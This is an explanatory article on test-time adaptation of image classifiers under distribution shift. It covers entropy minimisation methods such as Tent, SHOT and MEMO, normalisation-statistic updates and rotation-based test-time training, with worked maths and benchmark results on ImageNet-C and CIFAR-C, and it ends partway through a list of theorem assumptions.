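# Test-time adaptation by entropy minimisation and self-supervised losses, and its assumption of open-loop inference

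## Distribution shift and models that keep learning after deployment

Test-time adaptation is a family of machine-learning methods that change a trained model's parameters while the model is in use. The parameters are the numbers, often many millions of them, that are learned in training and determine the model's output for each input. Developers usually stop changing them at release. Test-time adaptation keeps changing them without being given correct answers, using only the new inputs and the model's own outputs.

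The usual reason to adapt a model after deployment is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train the model (the source) and the data it meets in use (the target). Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) collected ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts in *WILDS*. In one, a tumour detector is trained on tissue slides from a few hospitals and then used at another. In another, an animal recogniser is used on images from new camera traps.

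An image classifier is a model that sorts photographs into fixed categories such as "dog" or "truck". It outputs a predicted probability for each category, and these probabilities add up to one. Its answer is the category with the highest probability. Suppose that every photograph in its training set shows a clear day, and that it is then used on photographs taken in fog. Fog doesn't change the correct category, but it lowers the contrast and softens the edges, so the values passing through the network drift away from those produced in training. The classifier may then spread its probability over several categories, or put most of it on a wrong one.

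In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while the relation between input and correct answer, p(y|x), stays the same. The large majority of test-time adaptation methods address this kind of shift, according to Xiao and Snoek (2024) in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*. In a label shift, the proportions of the categories change, as when a disease becomes more common among the patients at a screening clinic. Both shifts often occur together in real deployments.

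### The corruption benchmarks

Most of the evidence on test-time adaptation comes from three sets of artificially damaged photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C from the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. Their software applies 15 types of corruption in four groups:

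- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruption types comes at five severities, giving 75 damaged versions of each picture. The fog is a randomly generated texture, different for each image. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions to two collections of much smaller pictures, with 10 and 100 categories respectively and 10,000 test images each. Every damaged picture is a copy of a clean one, so it keeps the same correct label. Experimenters use the labels to score the model's answers but withhold them from the model as it adapts.

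Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers to train networks on clean images and use the corruptions only for testing. Because some corruptions are harder than others, they also proposed a score that divides a network's errors on one corruption, summed over the five severities, by those of AlexNet, an early deep network. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier that gets 23.9% of clean ImageNet pictures wrong, scores 66 on fog, meaning it makes 66% as many errors as AlexNet. Work on test-time adaptation more often reports plain accuracy or error, commonly at severity 5 alone.

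Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested a frozen classifier on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. Its average accuracy over the 15 corruptions fell from 86.90% at severity 1 to 74.92% at severity 3 and 56.49% at severity 5. But it still classified at least 90% of the images correctly in the mildest fog, where there was hardly any shift to correct, and it stayed comparatively accurate under the weather corruptions as a group, even at high severity. A method can therefore improve average accuracy substantially by helping with noise and blur, while having little effect, or doing some harm, in light fog.

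A known weakness of the benchmarks is that the damage is synthetic. Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to synthetic changes may not transfer to the shifts found in deployment, and they cite a technique that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite imagery. The three corruption sets are still the usual test. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested a new adaptation method on exactly these three in *The Batch Size Can Be One*.

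### The update loop

In ordinary training, a loss is a number that measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply. A gradient step moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

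A deployed model has no correct answers to compare with its predictions, so nobody can compute its task error. Test-time adaptation instead uses a surrogate loss that needs no labels. Many methods use prediction entropy, which measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are. It is zero when one category has all the probability and highest when every category is equally likely. Other methods treat the model's own prediction as the correct answer, called a pseudo-label. Still others use a self-supervised task, whose answer comes from the input itself. For example, a method can rotate an image by 90 degrees and have the network predict the angle.

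During deployment, the model receives a stream of inputs, either one at a time or in batches that it processes together. The method performs three steps for each input or batch.

1. Receive the next input or batch.
2. Predict, using the current parameters.
3. Compute a label-free loss and update the parameters.

The loop then starts again with the changed parameters. Guha Majumdar and Saha write this process as θₜ = A(θₜ₋₁, Bₜ), where Bₜ is the batch that arrives at time t and A is the adaptation procedure. In their main experiment, each condition began with a fresh copy of the original model and used 10,000 images in batches of 200. The gradient-based methods took one step per batch, so they made 50 updates per condition.

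Some methods update the model before predicting instead of after. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) update the model on an image before predicting its category. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) introduced an entropy method that predicts first by default, so a gradient step on one batch affects only later batches.

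Three choices define a method within this loop: the loss, the parameters it may change, and what the method carries over from one input to the next. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort a much wider literature by nearly the same choices and add a fourth heading for the purpose of the updates.

The choice of parameters often falls on the normalisation layers. These are small components, repeated through a network, that keep the values passing between its other layers in a standard range. Each works on one channel of values at a time, in two stages:

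x̄ = (x − μ) / σ, and then x′ = γx̄ + β

The layer subtracts the mean μ and divides by the standard deviation σ, then applies a scale γ and a shift β that the network learned in training. Fog changes the mean and spread of many channels, and recomputing μ and σ from foggy pictures can bring those channels back towards their usual range without using a gradient. Updating γ and β does require a gradient, but γ and β together make up less than 1% of the parameters in the networks that Wang and colleagues used.

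The type of normalisation also matters, because batch normalisation estimates μ and σ across a batch, and a single image gives a poor estimate. Sun and colleagues wanted to adapt to one image at a time, so they used group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each input, as does the layer normalisation common in transformer networks. Researchers now test on several types of normalisation. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026), for example, covers image models with group normalisation and with layer normalisation.

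A method can also update far more parameters than this, up to all of them. Updating more parameters can correct a wider range of errors, but a bad update then does more damage. Niu and colleagues recommend updating the smallest set of parameters that can capture the expected shift.

Sun and colleagues tested their method with and without carrying updates over from one image to the next. The standard version takes ten gradient steps on randomly cropped and flipped copies of one image, predicts, and then discards the updated parameters. The online version takes a single step per image and keeps the result, which worked better on the corrupted benchmarks. On ImageNet-C, its accuracy had risen markedly after 10,000 images and was still climbing towards the end of the 50,000. But this depended on each stream holding one kind of corruption, or one that changed gradually, so that what the network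 learned from one image was useful for the next. Keeping the updates also lets a harmful one affect later predictions, which resetting the parameters after each image prevents.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) also includes methods in which the operator gathers the entire target dataset, adapts the model over several passes, and only then produces answers. This gives the method more data to learn from, but is unsuitable when each input needs an answer on arrival.

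### What data each setting needs

Like test-time adaptation, several older methods adapt a model from source to target. They differ mainly in the data they require, and Wang and colleagues classify four of them by this difference. In the table below, x is an input, y is its correct label, and s and t mark source and target.

| Setting | Source data | Target data | Loss during training | Loss during deployment |
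|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | none | inputs and labels | L(xᵗ, yᵗ) | none |
| Domain adaptation | inputs and labels | inputs | L(xˢ, yˢ) + L(xˢ, xᵗ) | none |
| Test-time training | inputs and labels | inputs | L(xˢ, yˢ) + L(xˢ) | L(xᵗ) |
| Fully test-time adaptation | none | inputs | none | L(xᵗ) |

To fine-tune the tumour detector it acquired from elsewhere, the hospital would need its pathologists to label some of their own slides and an engineer to train the model further on those labels. Domain adaptation requires no new labels, but the engineer needs the original labelled slides as well as the hospital's unlabelled ones, and patient privacy may prevent the original slides from being shared.

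In test-time training, the developer first trains the model jointly on tumour detection and a self-supervised task, with most layers shared between them. After release, the self-supervised loss L(xᵗ) updates the shared layers using only the hospital's unlabelled slides, and this also changes the tumour detector built on those layers. The developer must therefore plan for adaptation before training and choose a self-supervised task for which better performance also improves tumour detection.

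Fully test-time adaptation skips this preparation and needs only a trained model and the test inputs. For Tent, the model must already perform the task, output probabilities, and allow gradients to be computed. Wang and colleagues avoid using the source data because a developer may withhold it for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit, and because reprocessing it during deployment may take too much computation. Niu and colleagues judge fully test-time adaptation more practical when only a finished model is available, but also more prone to drift and to collapse, in which an adapting model gives the same few answers whatever the input.

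Domain generalisation is not in the table. Researchers in this area try to prepare a model for unseen targets through varied source data or the way they train it. They then deploy the model frozen, without using the target inputs to adapt it.

### Open-loop and closed-loop inference

Inference means running a trained model on new inputs. It is open-loop when the model's outputs don't affect later inputs. For example, when a classifier sorts an archive of stored X-rays, the forty-first image is the same whatever the classifier outputs for the fortieth. If the classifier adapts as it runs, an earlier update may change its output for the forty-first image, but not the image itself.

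A model that steers a car, by contrast, is a policy, which means it maps observations to actions, in this case camera images to steering angles. If the angle is a few degrees too far to the left, the car moves left, and the next image shows the road from a position the car would not otherwise have reached. Engineers call this a closed-loop system because the model's outputs act on the world and so affect its later inputs.

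Researchers developed and tested the main methods of test-time adaptation on open-loop problems. In their online experiments, Sun and colleagues shuffled an entire test set so that the order would not affect the result, then treated it as a stream of incoming images. They also tested on recorded video, whose frames no prediction could alter. Wang and colleagues shuffled their test images too, and gave every method the same order. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran each method on the same sequence of batches. Such comparisons are possible only because no method's predictions influence its later inputs.

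Newer protocols make the streams harder, but the experimenters still decide the sequence of inputs. The "wild" tests in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* include single images, shifting proportions of categories, and mixtures of corruptions. Hwang and colleagues also present the categories in long blocks, so that many go unseen for thousands of steps. In *WISE-ATTA* (2026), where methods may request a few correct labels along the way, each stream runs straight through a fixed evaluation set.

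Koh and colleagues explicitly limited their benchmark of real-world shifts to settings in which the data distribution is independent of the model. They named recommendation systems, dialogue agents and fraud detection among the applications where that independence can fail. It can also fail for robots. Niu and colleagues, whose survey covers adaptation methods for robots and vehicles, describe the feedback in those settings as "delayed, action-dependent, and often safety-critical".

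## Minimising the entropy of predictions

A classifier's output already contains everything needed to compute its prediction entropy. For one input, with probability p_c on category c, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where the sum runs over all the categories. With natural logarithms, a classifier with ten categories has an entropy of 2.30 when it spreads its probability evenly, and 0.54 when one category has 90% and the other nine share the rest equally.

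Researchers had long added an entropy term to the loss in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues were the first to use entropy as the only loss for adapting a model during deployment, and most later methods build on this approach. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of methods for data streams whose conditions keep changing, calls it the foundation of most work in that area.

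### How Tent works

Before the first batch arrives, Tent discards the means and standard deviations that the classifier's normalisation layers stored during training, and freezes every parameter except the scales γ and shifts β of those layers. It then handles each batch in four steps.

1. The batch passes through the network. Each normalisation layer computes μ and σ from this batch, normalises with them, and applies its current γ and β.
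2. The network outputs its probabilities, which give the answers for the batch.
3. Tent averages the entropy over the B inputs in the batch: L = (1/B) Σ Hᵢ.
4. A backward pass computes the gradient of L for every γ and β, and one gradient step changes them.

Tent uses the new μ and σ to make predictions for the batch they come from, but its updates to γ and β only take effect from the next batch. It could run the same batch through the network again with the updated values, but by default it skips this to save computation. An offline version adapts on the whole target set before making any predictions.

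Wang and colleagues also tried updating other parts of the network. Updating all the parameters never improved on the frozen model. Updating only the last layer could improve accuracy at first, but further steps reduced it. Errors also rose when they left out the new μ and σ.

Wang's doctoral thesis, *Learning to Generalize in Dynamic Environments* (2022), which includes this work, describes entropy minimisation as a feedback mechanism that closes the loop at test time. This loop runs from the model's predictions to its parameters and doesn't include the inputs, so running Tent on a stored set of photographs is still open-loop inference in the sense used here.

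### What one step does to a prediction

The effect of the loss is easiest to see with two categories. Let p be the probability of "dog" and 1 − p the probability of "cat". The log-odds, z = log(p / (1 − p)), are positive when "dog" is more probable, negative when "cat" is, and zero at a tie. The entropy and its derivatives are

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

dH/dp = −log p + log(1 − p) = −z

dp/dz = p(1 − p)

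and the chain rule gives

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

A gradient step of size η therefore changes z to z + η z p(1 − p).

For a photograph with p = 0.70, the log-odds z is log(0.70/0.30) = 0.847, and p(1 − p) is 0.21. A step of size 1 adds 0.847 × 0.21 = 0.178 to z, which raises z to 1.025 and p to about 0.736. The table gives the same calculation for other starting points.

| p before | Log-odds z | Change in z | p after |
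|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.847 | −0.178 | 0.264 |
| 0.55 | 0.201 | +0.050 | 0.562 |
| 0.70 | 0.847 | +0.178 | 0.736 |
| 0.82 | 1.516 | +0.224 | 0.851 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | +0.045 | 0.990 |

Since p(1 − p) is always positive, the direction of the step depends only on the sign of z, that is, on which answer already has the higher probability. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so if the photograph with p = 0.70 shows a cat, the step is the same and makes the model more confident in the wrong answer. The step is largest at about p = 0.82 and shrinks towards zero near a tie and near certainty, so moderately confident predictions have the most influence on the update.

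A step on z alone cannot correct a mistake, because it always moves z further from zero. It doesn't improve the probabilities either. Suppose that "dog" is the right answer for 70% of the photographs with p = 0.70. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. The step lowers this loss by 0.050 for each dog but raises it by 0.128 for each cat, so the average loss rises by about 0.003.

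With more categories, the derivative for the score z_k of category k, before the network converts its scores to probabilities, is

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k (log p_k + H)

Minimising entropy always raises the probability of the most probable category the most, even when that category is wrong. Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, give the example of an image from the second of five categories, with predicted probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Minimising entropy may push the probability of the first category to 1. One gradient step of size 1 on the scores raises it from 0.40 to 0.45 and lowers the probability of the correct category from 0.300 to 0.295.

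Han, Na and Hwang (2025), in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, point out that the updates stop when a prediction is either perfectly even or perfectly certain. A trained model rarely starts from even probabilities, so in practice the updates push its predictions towards certainty.

### Why the loss can still reduce error

Tent changes the log-odds of all the images together, through the shared parameters γ and β, so a step that lowers the entropy of most predictions in a batch can change the answer for the rest. Suppose three photographs of dogs have log-odds of 1.5, 1.2 and −0.1 for "dog", so the classifier gets the third one narrowly wrong. The only adjustable parameter is a shift b, which starts at zero and is added to all three values. The first two photographs contribute 0.224 and 0.213 to the step, and the third contributes −0.025. The average is 0.137,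 so a step of size 1 raises the third photograph's log-odds to about 0.04 and changes its answer to "dog".

The same update can just as easily make a right answer wrong. With log-odds of −1.5, −1.2 and 0.1, the two wrong answers would change the right one to "cat". If the shift in the original example keeps growing, the model eventually labels photographs of cats as "dog" too, which is a simple case of collapse.

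A shared update helps only if confident predictions are right more often than less confident ones. Wang and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100-C, predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates, and stronger corruption raised both entropy and task loss. The link between entropy and loss is much weaker during adaptation. Across all 75 combinations of corruption and severity, the changes in entropy and task loss had a rank correlation of only 0.22, so a large fall in entropy isn't good evidence of a large fall in error.

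Another, older argument for minimising entropy concerns a classifier's decision boundary, the set of inputs at which two categories tie. Entropy is highest near the boundary, so moving the boundary from a dense group of inputs into a sparse region lowers the average entropy. If each category forms its own group, with a gap in between, the boundary should lie in that gap. *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004) used this idea to train classifiers on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The training objective was the ordinary loss on the labelled examples plus λ times the entropy on the unlabelled ones.

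Grandvalet and Bengio tested entropy minimisation on artificial data with 50 input variables and two overlapping categories. Averaged over all settings, the error was 14.9% when the classifier ignored the unlabelled examples, 14.1% with the entropy term, and 10.4% when every example had a label. Unlabelled examples were most useful when the categories overlapped little. Grandvalet and Bengio stress that this has to be assumed about the data, because for some distributions unlabelled examples contain no information about the labels.

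One of their experiments deliberately broke the assumption. The data still formed two groups, but the correct boundary ran through the middle of each. They chose λ by testing on held-out labelled examples, which set it close to zero, so the entropy term did no damage. Tent has no labelled examples for this check, and it applies the entropy loss at full strength whether or not the categories form separate groups.

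### The helpful phase and the harmful phase

Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, tested whether Tent depends on images that the classifier already gets right. They split the ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise at severity 3 into one set for adaptation and another for measuring accuracy. Adapting on the full adaptation set raised accuracy on the other set by 12.38 points. The gain was still 10.50 points when they removed every adaptation image that the classifier initially got right, about 45% of the total. It was 7.88 points when they removed every image whose correct category was among the classifier's ten most probable.

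This result weakens the explanation that confident, correct predictions help correct the others. Press and colleagues looked for another explanation in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each image just before its final layer. As Tent adapts the network, the embeddings form tighter groups and the groups move apart. Images can therefore be grouped with others of the same class even if the network's initial predictions for them were wrong.

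This raises accuracy at first, because the groups stay close to the average embeddings of the training images in the corresponding categories. The final layer, which Tent leaves unchanged, can then assign them to the right categories. Later the groups drift away from the training embeddings, and accuracy falls.

Press and colleagues measured both effects in a ResNet-50 over 50,000 steps on three collections of corrupted images, using 16 broad categories. Grouping became tighter in more than 98% of cases in both phases, even in the later phase, when accuracy was falling. In that phase, a larger drift from the training embeddings went with a larger loss of accuracy (correlation −0.79).

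The length of the helpful phase varied with the data, so no fixed number of steps works for every dataset. Measuring the drift requires training images, which fully test-time adaptation doesn't have. Instead, Press and colleagues counted how many predictions changed during adaptation, giving more weight to those that had started out confident. Many changes suggest that the classifier was inaccurate on these data before adaptation. Over 23 datasets, the resulting estimates of its original accuracy were off by 5.75 points on average.

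Adaptation can also reach different solutions with similarly low entropy. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* reports repeated runs of DeYO, a later method that minimises entropy on selected images. The runs used images with zoom blur at the highest severity, presented one at a time, and differed only in their random seed. Two of them finished with nearly equal entropies of 0.247 and 0.241, but their accuracies were 45.1% and 34.6% respectively.

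### Tent's results in 2020

Wang and colleagues reported that offline Tent reduced the frozen classifier's error from 40.8% to 14.3% on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, and from 67.2% to 37.3% on CIFAR-100-C. Test-time training had errors of 17.5% and 45.0% on the same two benchmarks. On ImageNet-C, averaged over all severities, Tent's error was 44.0% online and 42.3% offline. The best published method at the time, a form of robust training with extra stylised images, had an error of 47.4%.

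The same paper also reports failures. Tent reduced the error from 18.2% to 10.0% after one pass through the data when a network trained on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) was used on handwritten digits (MNIST). In the reverse direction, it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. A method that trained jointly on the source and target data reduced the error on that task to 38.7%, so the target images did contain usable information.

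Entropy minimisation may do poorly here because a network trained only on plain handwritten digits doesn't place photographs of the same digit close together, so tighter groups would not correspond to digits. This explanation is more plausible than the high starting error, since Press and colleagues obtained gains from images that were all misclassified at the start.

Tent also failed to improve accuracy on two test sets built by repeating the original collection procedures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Classifiers make more errors on these new photographs than on the original test images, although the photographs have no added noise, blur or fog.

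### How much comes from normalisation alone

Tent combines the entropy step with new normalisation statistics, which can be tested on their own. On CIFAR-10-C, the statistics lowered the error from 40.8% to 17.3%, and the entropy step lowered it by only three more points. On CIFAR-100-C, the statistics lowered the error by 24.6 points and the entropy step by a further 5.3. The entropy step mattered more on ImageNet-C, where it lowered the error from 49.9% with the statistics alone to 44.0%.

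Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, studied this simpler method in detail. To steady the estimates from small batches, they mixed the training statistics μₛ with those of the n new images, μₜ:

μ = N/(N + n) · μₛ + n/(N + n) · μₜ

and did the same for the variance. N acts as a pretend number of training images. A large N keeps the model close to its original behaviour, and N = 0 ignores the training statistics, as Tent does.

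On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50's error relative to AlexNet's, averaged over all corruptions, fell from 76.7% to 62.2%. With N = 0, the adapted network needed about eight images to outperform the frozen one, and 32 images were enough for most of the gain. When the training statistics kept most of the weight, a single image lowered the relative error to 71.4%. All 25 network designs that Schneider and colleagues tested improved, typically by about ten points.

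They conclude that the features a network relies on are often still present in a corrupted picture, but with the wrong mean and spread. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, observed the same thing inside a network, where corruption pushed values outside the range seen in training and recomputing the statistics brought them back. Their version scored 60.28% on ImageNet-C and also made the predicted probabilities more reliable.

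Both groups found limits to the method:

- **Mixed conditions.** When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities together, the ResNet-50's error barely moved, from 61.1% to 60.9%. A frozen network with group normalisation did better, at 57.3%. Averages over a batch are useful only if its images have the same thing wrong with them.
- **Large-scale pre-training.** Two networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures gained nothing. The smaller one's score went from 51.7% to 51.6%, and the larger one's got worse, from 45.7% to 47.3%. Nado and colleagues also report mixed results with pre-training.
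- **Harder natural images.** The error stayed above 99% on ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs selected because classifiers fail on them. Schneider and colleagues think the learned features themselves are at fault there, which new averages can't repair.

Guha Majumdar and Saha compared Tent with its normalisation step alone across all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. New normalisation statistics alone raised accuracy by 12.17 points on average, and Tent raised it by 13.29. They caution that the confidence intervals for these gains overlap widely, so the ranking isn't certain. However, much of that width comes from differences between the conditions, which were the same for both methods. Tent was ahead at every severity and in all four groups of corruptions, so a small advantage over normalisation alone seems likely.

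Each adaptation method was less accurate than the frozen classifier in six or seven of the 75 conditions, mostly those with slight changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus. Nearly the same conditions were affected with and without the entropy step, which suggests that much of the harm comes from replacing good training statistics with noisier ones from a batch of 200.

### Adding a term for diverse predictions

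A model that gives every image the same answer with full confidence has zero entropy. Liang, Hu and Feng added a second term to rule this out in their method, SHOT. Let p̂ be the average of the predicted probabilities over all the target images. SHOT minimises

mean entropy of the predictions − entropy of p̂

Suppose there are 100 images, half of dogs and half of cats. A model that confidently labels 50 as "dog" and 50 as "cat" has a mean entropy of zero, while p̂ is (0.5, 0.5) and has an entropy of 0.69, so the loss is −0.69. A model that confidently labels all 100 as "dog" also has a mean entropy of zero, but p̂ is (1, 0) and has an entropy of zero, so the loss is zero. Subtracting the entropy of p̂ therefore gives the degenerate solution a higher loss.

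The extra term favours equal use of all the categories, whether or not they are equally common. If 95 of the 100 photographs really show dogs, an even split still gives the lowest loss. The term protects against one error by assuming little label shift.

SHOT also updates different parameters from Tent. It treats the network as a feature extractor followed by a classifier, then freezes the classifier and updates the extractor so that the features of target images resemble those the classifier was trained on. A third loss term reduces the harm from wrong initial predictions. For each category, SHOT averages the features of the target images, weighted by their predicted probability for that category. It then gives each image the label of the nearest average and trains on these pseudo-labels. An image with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 for its top two categories can be given the second label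 if its features are closer to that category's average.

On Office-Home, a benchmark of everyday objects in several visual styles, SHOT raised the best average accuracy from 67.6% to 71.8%. It needs the complete target set and makes several passes through the data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SHOT can reach lower error than Tent with more computation. For a hard shift from computer-rendered objects to real photographs, they also tried Tent with SHOT's choice of parameters, updating every layer except the final classifier. Tent lowered the error from 56.1% to 45.6% with its usual parameters and to 39.6% with SHOT's.

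### Using several copies of one image

Tent needs a batch, because with a single image the easiest way to lower the entropy is to raise the probability of whichever class the network already ranks highest. *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) uses entropy with one image at a time, treating each independently. It makes several altered copies of the image, runs the network on each, and averages the resulting probabilities. It then takes one gradient step on all of the network's parameters to lower the entropy of this average, and classifies the original image with the updated network.

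The order of averaging matters. If half the copies get a confident "dog" and the other half a confident "cat", each prediction has zero entropy, but their average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.69. MEMO can only reduce its loss to zero by making the predictions both confident and the same. The general relation, for predictions pᵢ with average p̄, is

H(p̄) = mean of H(pᵢ) + mean of KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

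where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a prediction lies from the average and is zero when they are identical. MEMO minimises the whole of the left-hand side. SHOT's first two terms amount to maximising the KL part, but over different images rather than copies of one. So SHOT pushes the predictions for different images apart, and MEMO pulls the predictions for copies of the same image together.

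MEMO's extra information comes from the choice of alterations. A person decides in advance that, say, a small rotation or a change of colour shouldn't affect the category. Zhang and colleagues used a standard set of alterations that excludes anything similar to the corruptions in the benchmarks. Accuracy was 1 to 8 points higher than the frozen model's. On ImageNet-A, where new normalisation statistics had not raised accuracy, the gain was 1 to 4 points.

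Updating the network was also better than averaging the predictions for the copies, by 1 to 10 points on ImageNet-C and on a set of artistic renderings. For each image, MEMO needs a forward pass for every copy and a backward pass through the whole network. Nothing learned from one image benefits the next, but MEMO's accuracy also doesn't depend on how the images are batched or ordered. In Wang's thesis, Tent lost accuracy with small batches and failed when images arrived sorted by category, while neither change affected MEMO.

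### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

Tent's original results are a poor baseline for newer methods, because later papers use other networks, often report only the highest severity, and usually require predictions as the data arrive. Each row of the table therefore compares the frozen model, Tent and a recent method using results from a single paper. All figures are error rates at severity 5.

| Benchmark and network | Source | Frozen | Tent | Recent method |
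|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-26 | Dip and Etemad | 43.13% | 19.45% | SPeaR, 16.93% |
| CIFAR-100-C, ResNeXt-29 | Dip and Etemad | 46.45% | 31.85% | SPeaR, 30.69% |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | Dip and Etemad | 80.81% | 61.21% | SPeaR, 54.80% |
| CIFAR-10-C, vision transformer | Han and colleagues | 28.2% | 23.5% | REM, 9.4% |
| ImageNet-C, vision transformer | Han and colleagues | 55.8% | 51.0% | REM, 39.2% |

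The first three rows come from *SPeaR* (Dip and Etemad, 2026), which adapted to each corruption separately in batches of 256. The method keeps all the original parameters fixed and inserts new scales and shifts early in the network, as few as 64 numbers. It minimises entropy only until the batch average falls below a threshold, and adds a term like SHOT's to encourage diverse predictions and a penalty for large changes.

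The last two rows use a harder protocol, in which the 15 corruptions follow one another and the model is never reset to its original state. REM, the method of Han and colleagues, masks progressively larger parts of each image. It trains the model's predictions for heavily masked versions to match those for less masked ones, and requires entropy to rise with the amount of masking. A supervised reference reached 6.4% and 35.7% under this protocol, so REM has closed most of the gap to supervised performance on both benchmarks.

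Plain entropy minimisation also remains competitive when the model is prepared beforehand. *DOME* (2026) first trains the model on synthetic shifts, then adapts it with the basic entropy loss. It reached 66.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C, just ahead of DeYO at 66.4%.

Tent still performs poorly with small batches. When Dip and Etemad reduced the batch size from 256 to 4, Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 19.45% to 58.29%, well above the frozen network's, and its error on CIFAR-100-C reached 94.64%. SPeaR's error stayed below the frozen network's on all three benchmarks and was 24.70% on CIFAR-10-C. SPeaR needs its diversity term to achieve this kind of result. In an experiment without mixed normalisation statistics, removing the term raised the error on CIFAR-10-C from 23.99% to 58.72%.

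These comparisons also depend on how carefully researchers reproduce each other's methods. EATA minimises entropy only on images that the model classifies confidently and that are not too similar to earlier ones. Guha Majumdar and Saha's own version of EATA had almost the same average gain as new normalisation statistics alone, and they suggest that the filter left too few images to learn from. In Dip and Etemad's tests, EATA beat Tent on all three benchmarks at the largest batch size.

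On ImageNet-C, the best ResNet-50 result in the table is an error of 54.80%, compared with 23.9% for this type of network on clean images. Adaptation recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to severe corruption. A better starting model can help more than adaptation. Dip and Etemad tested a vision transformer trained on a larger set of images, and its error without adaptation was 48.37%. Adapting it with SPeaR in batches of 256 lowered this to 32.10%.

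## Self-supervised surrogate losses

A self-supervised loss takes its training signal from the input, whereas entropy minimisation takes it from the model's own predictions. The method alters an image or hides part of it, and trains the model to predict the change or the missing part. Researchers call this a proxy or auxiliary task, and progress on it is useful only if it also improves the model's answers on the main task.

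### Predicting an image's rotation

Sun and colleagues introduced test-time training with a network that splits into two branches. A shared feature extractor, with parameters θₑ, computes features from an image. The main branch (θₘ) uses them to predict the image's category, and the self-supervised branch (θₛ) uses them to predict how far the image has been rotated (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). In the ImageNet version, the branches split after the third of four groups of layers.

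1. During training, every labelled photograph contributes the sum of two losses, lₘ(x, y; θₑ, θₘ) + lₛ(x; θₑ, θₛ). The first is the ordinary classification loss, and the second is the same kind of loss for the angle.
2. When a test image arrives, gradient steps on lₛ alone update θₑ. The main branch doesn't change.
3. The main branch classifies the original image using features from the updated extractor.

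The standard version restores the original extractor before each new image, while the online version keeps the updates.

The online version averaged 20.4% error over the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. Sun and colleagues compared it with a domain adaptation method that also used rotation but had the entire unlabelled test set in advance. That method averaged 22.6% and did worse on 13 of the 15 corruptions. Their explanation is that domain adaptation has to find features that suit both source and target, while the online version can forget the source.

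Some of the benefit comes from learning the rotation task during training. On CIFAR-10.1, a set of newly collected photographs in the style of CIFAR-10, a network trained only to recognise objects had an error of 17.4%. Training jointly on object recognition and rotation lowered the error to 16.7% with the network frozen at test time, and the standard version of test-time training lowered it to 15.9%. These gains are small, but Tent did not improve accuracy on this kind of shift.

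Rotation is a poor surrogate when the angle is too easy or too hard to predict. On a set of video frames, adaptation raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% and on ships from 66.7% to 77.8%, but left accuracy on aeroplanes at 70.2%. Most of the aeroplane frames that Sun and colleagues inspected had black margins on two sides, which revealed the angle. In other frames the aeroplane was alone in the sky, and even a person often couldn't tell which way up the picture was. In *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022), Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues found five ImageNet categories, mostly photographed from above, on which rotation training reduced accuracy.

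The standard version is also slow. Each gradient step needs a forward and a backward pass for every altered copy of the image, so ten steps on 32 copies would take about 640 times as long as an ordinary prediction. In preliminary tests, Sun and colleagues found that one larger step worked almost as well as ten. They also found that about 80% of images had a rotation loss so low that skipping adaptation for them had little effect on accuracy.

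### When a step on the surrogate lowers the task loss

Sun and colleagues proved that a positive inner product between the gradients of the task loss and the surrogate loss, ⟨∇lₘ, ∇lₛ⟩ > 0, is sufficient for test-time training to help. A small enough gradient step on the surrogate loss then also lowers the task loss.

The theorem covers a single gradient step on one input x with correct answer y. It assumes that

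- the task loss is differentiable and convex in the parameters, which roughly means that it forms a single bowl
- the task loss is β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved
- neither gradient is ever longer than some bound G
- the inner product is greater than some positive number ε

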